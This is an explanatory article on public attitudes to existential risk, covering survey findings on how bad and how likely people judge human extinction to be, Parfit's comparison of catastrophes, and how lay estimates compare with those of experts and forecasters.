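# Public Attitudes to Existential Risk: How It Ranks Against Other Problems and How Much Is Spent on It

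## What existential risk is and how attitudes to it are measured

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The causes that researchers discuss most are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Researchers also include asteroid impacts and other natural hazards, but think them much less likely. Psychologists and pollsters have asked the public how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how hard society should work to prevent it. Much of the psychological evidence comes from two papers. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how bad people judge extinction to be compared with catastrophes that leave survivors. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*,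 Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also asked how likely people think extinction is and where preventing it should rank among other social goals.

### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

The usual academic definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh. It covers premature extinction and cases in which people survive but permanently lose the chance of a desirable future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that the definition uses the word "premature" because humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down. Greaves's examples of catastrophes with survivors include a totalitarian world regime that technology makes permanent and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people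 the Earth can support.

Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for a risk of harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Writers set different thresholds for it. Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 1 to 5 percent of the people then alive, meets the first threshold but not the second.

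A nuclear war between the United States and Russia illustrates the differences between a global catastrophe, an existential catastrophe and extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate of more than 5 billion deaths, though other modellers expect less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. Five billion deaths would be a global catastrophe by anyone's threshold. Even without extinction, the war would also be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants never got beyond subsistence farming, but not if the survivors rebuilt. Extinction would require everyone to die, which ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause directly.

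American law uses a narrower definition. In a 2022 act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress defined existential risk only as the potential for human extinction and defined global catastrophic risk separately. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the broader academic definition, which is based on lost future value, rests on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not hold. Philosophers also disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that the answer depends on whether the happiness of people who might never be born counts, and on how much weight suffering gets.

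Survey researchers mostly avoid this argument by asking about extinction alone. Coleman and colleagues, in one of their studies, defined extinction as "such that no human being will ever live anymore". Asking only about extinction makes the question clear, but researchers learn little about attitudes to permanent dictatorship or to a collapse without recovery.

### Six attitudes that are easy to confuse

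A person can score high on one of the following and low on another.

- Badness is how great a loss the person thinks extinction would be if it happened. Schubert and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad".
- Likelihood is how probable the person thinks it is, usually as a percentage for this century or the next 100 years.
- Concern is how worried the person says they are, which mixes likelihood and badness. The polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".
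- Priority is the place the person gives to prevention when it competes with other goals for limited resources.
- Salience is whether the issue comes to mind, or makes the person's list of most important issues, when they think about politics.
- Willingness to pay is how much of their own money, directly or in taxes, the person would give up to lower the risk. Coleman and colleagues came near to this when they asked what share of world income should go to reducing extinction risk. But that is a question about everybody's money, and a generous answer costs the respondent nothing.

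Polls on AI from 2026 produced very different figures. In September, 73 percent of US adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A few months earlier, 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The first figure measures concern about something that "could potentially" happen, which is a low bar. The second measures perceived likelihood, and the third measures salience. Conclusions about public opinion on AI risk therefore depend on which figure is quoted.

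Suppose a survey respondent gives extinction the worst possible score for badness, puts its chance this century at 10 percent, and says she is very concerned. She then ranks reducing the risk of extinction sixth among eight goals for society, well below healthcare and poverty. Is it a mistake to fear extinction and still not put its prevention first?

Dana's answers may be consistent. One way to check is to compare expected values. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Dana believes that another $1 billion of prevention would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that would avert roughly 8,000 expected deaths. If she also believes that $1 billion would save 20,000 lives in hospitals, then by her own figures spending it on healthcare would save more lives. Her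 10 percent estimate does not enter the calculation, which depends on how much the money would change the probability of extinction.

The result depends on whose lives Dana counts. Bostrom estimates that at least 10 million billion people could live in the future. If she gave each of them the same weight as a patient today, the same one-in-a-million reduction would be worth at least 10 billion lives, more than any hospital could save. Many people do not reason that way. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some respondents may care more about relieving present suffering than about safeguarding the future, some may doubt that anyone can find measures that work, and others may think extinction is inevitable. They say they did not measure these beliefs in detail, so their data don't show which matters most.

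Coleman and colleagues asked people for a required likelihood, meaning how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority. If Dana gave a required likelihood of 5 percent, estimated the actual chance at 10 percent and still ranked extinction sixth, her three answers would be inconsistent.

### Samples, question formats and averages

Pollsters get closest to a representative sample by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of selection, and then weighting the answers to match the population. Opt-in panels consist of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for payment. YouGov uses such a panel, and selects and weights its panelists to resemble the country. Psychologists more often take whoever accepts the task on a site such as Prolific and report the answers without weighting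 them. This is a bigger problem for a claim such as "the median American thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance" than for an experiment, where random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair. People who take online surveys for money may differ from those who don't, and the margin of error doesn't account for such differences.

Survey results depend on question format as much as on sampling. In April 2023 YouGov presented Americans with nine possible causes of extinction, and 44 percent called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. That same month the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked people to write down the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without giving them a list, and 12 percent named AI (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). The samples differed (the Observatory used about 300 people from Prolific),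 but most of the gap probably comes from the question format. Someone who calls AI somewhat likely to end humanity when prompted may still write down nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as the three most likely causes. Open questions also leave more to the researcher's judgment. The Observatory counted "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology", and it describes its method as rough, partly because some participants did not take the questions seriously. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) used much the same open format in the United Kingdom.

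People who rate goals one at a time can call all of them vital, so a ranking, which requires them to choose, is a better guide to priority. Coleman and colleagues used both formats. In one sample, a majority agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority", while another sample ranked it sixth of eight on average. However, a ranking doesn't show how much more important people consider one goal than another, so the goal in sixth place could matter to them nearly as much as the first five, or hardly at all.

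For probability estimates, the median is a safer guide than the mean to the typical respondent's view. Suppose nine people put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent. The median, the middle answer, is 5 percent. The mean is about 20 percent, because the last two answers pull it up and nobody can answer below zero to offset them. Coleman and colleagues' first American sample also had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 20 percent. High answers are also the hardest to interpret, since some people write 50 percent when they mean they have no idea.

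Small changes in wording can also change people's answers. Schubert's team warned in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Future of Life Institute summary for general readers, that lay views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, because the questions are hard and most people have not thought much about them.

### Who took part in the two main studies

Schubert and colleagues first surveyed 183 Americans. They ran their main experiment on 1,251 British adults from Prolific, repeated it with 855 Americans, and gave a shorter version to 196 University of Oxford students. (The abstract gives a total of 2,507, but these four samples add up to 2,485.) For comparison, they also used an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups to recruit 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

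Some results come from far fewer people than the total samples. Schubert and colleagues split the British sample among five versions of the question, so 257 people saw the basic one. Only the 213 of them who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst went on to the key question, whether extinction is uniquely bad. The researchers call it uniquely bad if going from near-extinction to extinction is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction. Women made up only 35 percent of the British sample. The paper gives no fieldwork dates, but Schubert (2018) presented results from the same task in a talk, *Psychology of existential risk*, so this line of evidence began before most people had used an AI chatbot.

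Coleman and colleagues questioned 2,147 people in five studies.

| Study | Country and panel | Recruited | Kept | Fieldwork | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | US, Prolific | 198 | 185 | July 2022 | Badness, likelihood, required likelihood, spending |
| 1b | China, Lucid | 202 | 143 | February 2023 | Badness, likelihood, required likelihood |
| 2 | US, Prolific | 258 | 251 | March 2024 | Ranking of eight social goals |
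| 3 | US, Prolific | 1,000 | 1,000 | January 2023 | Experiment: some people first considered the death of a city of one million |
| 4 | US, Prolific | 605 | 568 | March 2023 | Experiment: some people first had 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value |

Study 3 used the city to try to counter scope insensitivity, the tendency of judgments to change little when the number of people affected changes a lot.

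The surveys in this set are small. Even a random sample of 185 people would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and one of 143 about 8 points. The Chinese data should be treated with particular caution because the researchers dropped 59 of the 202 people recruited there (29 percent) for failing an attention check, compared with 7 percent in the matching American study. Coleman and colleagues also note that they asked about extinction in general, and did not test whether naming a single cause would change the answers or compare extinction with lesser catastrophes.

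Timing may be the most serious limit. By the end of March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, 1,896 of the 2,147 people had answered. Opinion about AI has changed since then. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed near that level. Worry about extinction has grown mainly among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals were concerned in 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44 percent. The likelihood estimates from 2022 and early 2023 could therefore be too low for Americans today, at least for liberals. It is harder to guess whether the ranking of goals has changed,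 since people can become more worried about AI without caring less about healthcare.

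## How bad people think human extinction would be

Most people say that human extinction would be bad, but a sizeable minority do not. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans to choose between "bad" and "not bad", 78 percent chose "bad". Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction within the next 100 years and added a neutral option. In their surveys, 69 percent of the 2022 American sample, 70 percent of the Chinese sample and 66 percent of the 2024 American sample answered "bad". Between 21 and 27 percent of each sample answered "neither good nor bad", and 6 to 9 percent answered "good".

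Some of the neutral answers are probably not firm views. The 2024 sample also rated extinction from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 5.6, and 74 percent gave a score of 5 or more, although only 66 percent had called extinction bad in the previous question. So at least 19 of the 251 people did not call extinction bad but then rated it 5 or higher.

Others who answered "neither" or "good" may mean it. Antinatalists hold that it is wrong to bring people into existence. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes their position as making it obligatory to choose extinction, even if everyone born later would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off. Some religious believers expect the end of the world to lead to something better. The German broadcaster DW quotes Matthew Billet of the University of California, Irvine, who found that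 people can tolerate threats that distress others if they expect a utopia after the apocalypse and think their own actions matter to it. Respondents could easily have such an apocalypse in mind, although it is not extinction. Nobody knows how common either view is among people who gave these answers. Researchers at the Oregon Research Institute, in their plan for a survey project called *The End of the World*, suggest that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even positive about it, and they call the existing literature scanty.

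Coleman and colleagues also asked their 2022 American sample to rate the strength of various reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Respondents gave most weight to the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. Only the last is about people who would be alive at the time. Philosophers have defended versions of the other two. For example, in *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) examines the idea that early extinction would be regrettable because humanity still has work to complete.

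These ratings don't show how much of the badness people attribute to the deaths and how much to the lost future. Someone who cares only about the eight billion deaths could give the same score of 7 as someone who cares mainly about the lost future. Most of Coleman and colleagues' respondents pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone alive, with great suffering. They thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad.

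### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. Nearly everyone will rank these from best to worst in that order. Parfit asked whether the larger gap is between peace and 99 percent dead or between 99 percent dead and everyone dead. He predicted that most people would choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

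His argument needs four premises:

1. The survivors of the 99 percent war would eventually rebuild civilization.
2. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, humanity would so far have used a fraction of a second.
3. Much of what would happen in that future is valuable.
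4. Losing it makes the outcome worse, even though the people who would have enjoyed it never exist to miss it.

Parfit states the second premise outright and takes recovery for granted. To explain why the future is valuable, he points to two groups who disagree about almost everything else. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness of all the people who could have lived. Others think the sum of happiness has little value and care about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Parfit expected the highest achievements of this kind to come in future centuries, so this group too would see extinction as a far greater loss than a war that humanity survives.

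Schubert and colleagues used 80 percent in place of 99. With about 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths must therefore judge the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead to be four times the difference between 80 percent and 100 percent dead. Someone who also counts future lives adds them only to the second difference, because humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe. On Bostrom's estimate of at least 10 million billion future lives, the second difference becomes more than a million times the first. Asking people only how bad extinction is would not show which way they count, because extinction is the worst outcome either way.

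### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert and colleagues changed Parfit's wording in three ways. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, left the cause unspecified, and lowered the death toll to 80 percent to make recovery more believable. The lower toll also means that extinction kills a further 20 percent of people, compared with 1 percent in Parfit's version. The more believable recovery and the larger number of additional deaths should both make it easier to judge extinction uniquely bad, so the new version is a harder test of Parfit's prediction than his own wording.

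Only people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order went on to compare the two gaps. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions:

- The control version contained only the three outcomes.
- In the animals version, the catastrophes killed 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras.
- In the sterilization version, they left 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children but killed nobody.
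- The salience version added a reminder to consider long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction.
- The utopia version described a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or sadness. Humanity reached it both without a catastrophe and after recovering from the 80 percent catastrophe.

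The table gives the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad, with the number of people who answered the question in parentheses.

| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23 (213) | 19 (144) | 37 (65) | 86 (28) |
| Animals | 44 (221) | 35 (159) | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47 (208) | 29 (153) | – | – |
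| Salience | 50 (193) | 39 (147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 (215) | 67 (157) | 77 (82) | 95 (37) |

Parfit was right about most people. Every alternative version raised the share well above the control figure among the general public and the students, except that the American result for sterilization just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

One possible flaw is that the groups answering the final question were no longer quite random, because people who gave an unexpected ranking had dropped out. The imbalance was largest among the students, of whom 66 percent gave the expected ranking in the control group and 85 percent in the utopia group. The effect remains when the percentages are calculated from everyone who did the ranking. On that basis, 24 percent of students in the control group and 65 percent in the utopia group judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with 19 and 67 percent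 in the British sample and 16 and 60 percent in the American one.

People devoted to reducing existential risk answered very differently, and the utopian description made no significant difference to their answers. Schubert and colleagues suggest that judging extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for such work. That is plausible, but doing the work could also lead people to that judgment. Parfit's passage is famous among effective altruists, so many of these participants had probably seen the question before and knew the argument for the minority answer. The control figure comes from only 28 people.

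### Do people think mainly of the deaths?

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims, focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and neglect the long-term consequences. The sterilization version tests the claim about deaths most directly, since nobody dies in it. In that version, 53 percent of the British participants and 71 percent of the Americans still saw the greater difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent of people becoming sterile. If deaths were the whole explanation, most people's answers should have changed. Mass sterility still harms people alive now, many of whom want children, so this version reduces the immediate harm without removing it. The result supports the researchers' conclusion, though only weakly for Americans.

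The zebra result is harder to interpret. People may feel less for dying zebras than for dying humans, as the researchers assumed, and so think more about the future of the species. But many people also apply different principles to wild animals. Someone who cares about conservation may value zebras as a species and give little weight to individual zebras, while thinking of humans as individuals first. That person would give the same pair of answers, but not because sympathy for the human victims had distracted them from the long term.

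The salience version tests for neglect. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, the reminder changed the answers of about a third of the British participants who would otherwise have denied that extinction is uniquely bad, and about a quarter of the equivalent Americans. Neglect is therefore part of the explanation. But half of the British sample and most of the American one still thought the first 80 percent of deaths made the greater difference, even though they had just read that extinction would leave humanity with no future. The true effect of thinking about the future may also be smaller than these figures imply, because telling participants to consider long-term consequences hints at the answer the researchers have in mind.

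Participants who saw the reminder also read that recovery was possible. Nothing in the control version indicated that the survivors would recover, and Parfit's argument fails without recovery. A participant who assumed that a catastrophe killing 6.4 billion people would leave the rest to die out or live in misery for good would think most of the future was already lost at 80 percent. She could care a great deal about the long term and still say that the gap between 80 and 100 percent was the smaller one. Some of the people the reminder moved may have been thinking about the future all along, and changed only their view of what the survivors could do.

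Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected more carefully. But the association was small in the American sample (odds ratio 1.2), and the test was not designed to make people reflect, so this is weak evidence about what the public would conclude after deliberation.

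### Doubts about the future, and about the unborn

Some people may have thought about the long-term future and decided that it isn't worth much. In Schubert and colleagues' first survey, the Americans expected a surviving humanity's future to be only slightly better than the present (4.5 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good"). Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse. The correlation was 0.51, which means that expectations about the future account for about a quarter of the variation in how bad people said extinction was. General optimism was more weakly correlated with those ratings, at 0.32. These correlations don't prove that expectations affect how bad people think extinction would be, since a gloomy mood could lower both.

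An essay from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, also defends doubt about the future. It argues that humanity should make sure the future would be worth living in before colonizing the universe. Many lay people seem to set a high bar too. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, participants in one experiment wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would create a new world. The Center campaigns on suffering, so it has an interest in that finding. Still, anyone with that standard could reasonably doubt that losing a future like the present would be a great loss, though they would change their mind if that future had no sadness.

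Another objection applies however good the future is. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer explains it with two imaginary people. Eve would have a happy life, but if nobody creates her, she doesn't exist to complain. Zeke's life would consist of 60 years of suffering, so he has a very good complaint if somebody creates him. On this "person-affecting" view, the happiness of possible people gives no one a duty to create them, though their suffering is a reason not to. This view denies Parfit's fourth premise, that the loss of future lives makes extinction worse.

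Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could not justify it to those it affects. She argues that extinction would be wrong because of the pain and death of existing people and the psychological trauma, but not because it would prevent millions of births or end rational life and civilization. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute a central claim in this kind of argument, that people cannot have an interest in being brought into existence. The philosophical question remains open, so a control participant who chose the gap between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead was not necessarily mistaken.

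Few lay people seem to hold the person-affecting view strictly, however. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found that participants considered it good, rather than morally neutral, to create new happy people. The results of Schubert and colleagues' first survey were less clear. Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the Americans averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint. Those who thought it did were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad (r = 0.22).

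The utopia results are also evidence against a strict person-affecting view being the usual reason people don't find extinction uniquely bad. Someone who gives no weight to the happiness of people who may never exist should not care whether those people would be fairly happy or extremely happy. Yet the utopian description raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 53 percentage points in the British sample and 48 in the American one. The 23 percent of British and 33 percent of American participants who still did not find it uniquely bad are more likely to hold that view, although some may have continued to compare the outcomes by number of deaths or not believed in the utopia.

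It is less clear which part of the description changed people's answers. Schubert and colleagues attribute the difference between the salience and utopia versions to the quality of the future, but the utopia version also made recovery certain rather than possible. Its description of extinction added a line, found in none of the other versions, about the permanent loss of "all of human knowledge and culture". A participant could give no weight to unborn people's happiness and still be moved by that line, much as Parfit's believers in ideal goods would be. None of the five versions combined certain recovery with a future no better than today's, which would have helped to separate these effects.

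The utopia figures also do not describe what people think of extinction in the real world, where nobody can promise a future without war or sadness. The Americans in the first survey expected a future only slightly better than the present, so the salience figures of 39 and 50 percent are probably a better guide to what people would say if they thought about the long term and believed that humanity could recover. Even those figures do not measure how much worse people think extinction would be. A participant who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than losing 80 percent of humanity gives the same answer as one who thinks the final gap is slightly larger.

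People may also value humanity's survival for reasons that have little to do with the number of happy future lives. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference abstract, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that participants preferred a population of 1 million lasting 300,000 years to one of 1 billion lasting 300 years, even when the total number of people and their happiness were equal. Philosophers disagree about whether such a preference is justified. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, discusses recent arguments that humanity's existence has value in itself, beyond the welfare of future people. If many people agree, counting only future happiness would understate how bad they think extinction would be.

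## How likely people think extinction is

When researchers ask Americans for the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years, the median answer is usually 5 percent. An online survey of 395 Americans gave that median in July 2018, and Coleman and colleagues got the same result in 2022 and 2024. Chinese participants gave a median of 15 percent. In all three of Coleman and colleagues' samples, about three quarters of people put the chance at 1 percent or more.

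| Sample | Period | Median (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 395 Americans, 2018 | 50 years | 1 | 8 |
| Same people | 100 years | 5 | 16 |
| Same people | 500 years | 20 | 29 |
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 100 years | 5 | 20 |
| 143 Chinese, 2023 | This century | 15 | 23 |
| 251 Americans, 2024 | 100 years | 5 | 15 |

Coleman and colleagues had expected lower estimates in China, because people in collectivistic societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more optimistic about the future. The Chinese estimates were instead higher, but not significantly so (p = 0.10), and the 2022 American mean was almost as high as the Chinese one. This is too little evidence to conclude that Chinese people think extinction more likely than Americans do.

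### One set of answers, three different averages

In the American samples, a minority of high answers pulls the mean for 100 years up to three or four times the median. In 2018 the commonest answer was zero, which 20 percent of people gave. Another 12 percent said 1 percent, and 13 percent said 50 percent or more. Here is an invented set of 100 answers that fits all of those figures:

| Answer (%) | People | Answer × people |
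|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 5 | 14 | 70 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 30 | 15 | 450 |
| 50 | 7 | 350 |
| 95 | 6 | 570 |
| Total | 100 | 1,600 |

Forty-six people answer below 5 percent and the next 14 answer exactly 5, so the median is 5 percent. The 100 answers add up to 1,600, so the mean is 16 percent. More than half of that total comes from the 13 people who answer 50 percent or more. A journalist could truthfully report the most common answer (zero), the median (5 percent) or the mean (16 percent), and each would give readers a quite different idea of public opinion.

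Estimates for AI alone are just as skewed. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,407 US adults for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the answers to match the population. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. An estimated 13 percent of Americans would say there is no chance.

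That median is three times the usual American figure for extinction from all causes. One person couldn't consistently give both estimates, because extinction from all causes includes extinction from AI, but different people answered the two questions. Elsey and Moss also showed their participants a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anyone who read it before giving an estimate may have given a higher one as a result.

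### What moves the answers

Estimates of the chance of extinction depend heavily on the time frame. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports a median of 75 percent from a survey that set no time limit. That figure is surprisingly low, since humanity will end eventually. A national survey in 2017 asked about extinction from climate change, also without a deadline, and the median American put the chance at about one in three. The social scientist Spencer Greenberg got a similar result with the same question. When he asked about the next 50 years instead, the median fell to 1 percent.

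People pay less attention to how long the period is than to whether the question gives one at all. Someone who gave all three of the 2018 medians (1 percent for 50 years, 5 percent for 100 and 20 percent for 500) would be implying a risk of 1 percent in the first 50 years, about 4 percent in the second 50, and about 2 percent in each 50 years after that. This person probably picked a small round number and then larger ones for longer periods, but may think the danger will peak around the end of this century. Each participant answered all three questions, so the first answer probably influenced the others. If a separate group had answered each question, the medians might have been closer together.

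The response options affect people's estimates more than some changes of wording do. In 2018, people gave similar estimates whether the question said "go extinct" or "be wiped out". Greenberg offered 18 probabilities to choose from, six of them below 1 percent, and many people chose very small ones. In the first survey, the median estimate for extinction within 50 years was 1 in 10 million. Three repeats gave higher medians. The highest was 1 in 100, though 39 percent of participants in that survey still chose a figure below 1 in 10,000. In all of the surveys, more than 30 percent chose a figure below 1 in 10 million.

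The 2018 participants typed in a percentage and could use decimals, but only 4 percent of them gave an answer between 0 and 1 percent for the next 100 years. Some of the many people who answered zero must have rounded down a small probability. In Randle and Eckersley's 2013 survey of 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance". In that survey, 24 percent put the risk over 100 years at 50 percent or more, compared with 13 percent in 2018.

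Estimates changed most when researchers showed people the probabilities of other rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 and got a median of 5 percent. It then showed the same group a list of known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. With 8 billion people alive, 5 percent implies 400 million expected deaths and 1 in 15 million implies about 530.

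Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed this result with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People may not know the difference between 5 percent and one in a million until they have something to compare them with. Or a list containing very small numbers may lead them to give a very small number. When the researchers removed the lowest examples, several participants chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction is about as unlikely as anything on the list. The second round also replaced percentages with odds, so the examples may not explain the whole drop.

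Naming possible causes of extinction may raise people's estimates. In their March 2023 experiment, Coleman and colleagues mentioned nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic in the question. The control group's median was 12 percent, compared with 5 percent in their 2024 survey, where the question named no causes. These were separate samples, so the difference could have other explanations, including the publicity about AI in early 2023. A proper test would assign people at random to the two wordings.

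In the same experiment, people randomly assigned to a short lesson in expected value gave a median estimate of 5 percent, compared with 12 percent without the lesson. The mean was 15 percent with the lesson and 24 percent without it. The lesson gave no evidence about extinction, but it included practice in estimating probabilities, with an unlikely volcanic eruption as one of the examples. This may have made small numbers come to mind more easily, or people may have thought harder about their answers after working through such problems.

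There is less evidence on the effect of question order. In six experiments with 7,955 people, Silverman and Barnea (2025), in *The Prediction Order Effect*, found that people become more likely to forecast an improbable outcome, such as an underdog's victory, as they make more predictions. If the same happens with extinction, people would give higher estimates at the end of a long questionnaire. But these experiments were not about extinction, and choosing a winner is a different task from stating a percentage.

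### Experts and trained forecasters

Lay estimates are close to those of specialists. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated and debated the chances of various catastrophes. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, so the college graduates' 5 percent fell in between. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent among AI experts, 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 2 percent among the graduates.

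The agreement is weak evidence of how much the public knows. Lay people gave an estimate of 5 percent without the background material or the months of argument, and their estimate fell to 1 in 15 million when the question changed. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tested the experts or superforecasters in the same way. An employee of the institute, commenting on the forum post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If odds and examples reduced the experts' 6 percent only a thousandfold, their estimate would be about 1 in 17,000.

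The specialists also disagree with one another far more than the medians suggest. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, although they could earn money for persuasive arguments.

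Their track records don't settle the matter either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Experts who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about the long run than those who did badly. Among members of the public, the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. But skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to the next 80.

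The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and newer estimates come mostly from people who were already worried. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, gave a median estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is small seldom work on reducing it, so this figure does not represent expert opinion in general.

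AI researchers as a whole are less alarmed. Elsey and Moss cite a survey in which their median estimate was around 5 to 10 percent. But researchers usually answer a broader question than lay people do. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for example, they estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where people survive without control over their fate. The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public together, but the catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population. The 2022 tournament therefore remains the closest match for the lay figures on extinction.

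Specialists' estimates also depend on the time frame. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. Over the next 1,000 years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included the loss of half the population, their estimates were 40 and 30 percent.

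### Beliefs or guesses?

The best evidence that laypeople's estimates of extinction risk reflect real beliefs is that the median has been consistent. It was 5 percent, for periods of roughly a century, in four American or mostly online samples between 2018 and 2024. The 2018 participants also said they were fairly confident in their 100-year estimates. On a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"), their median answer was 65 and the most common answer was 100.

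However, 49 of those 395 people volunteered afterwards that they rarely or never think about human extinction. They may have been confident in a vague judgment rather than in the number they gave. Someone who feels certain that extinction is very unlikely might type 1 percent because it seems like the bottom of the scale, and then report complete confidence without having considered whether she meant 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A median could be stable because many people turn the same vague feeling into the same few round numbers.

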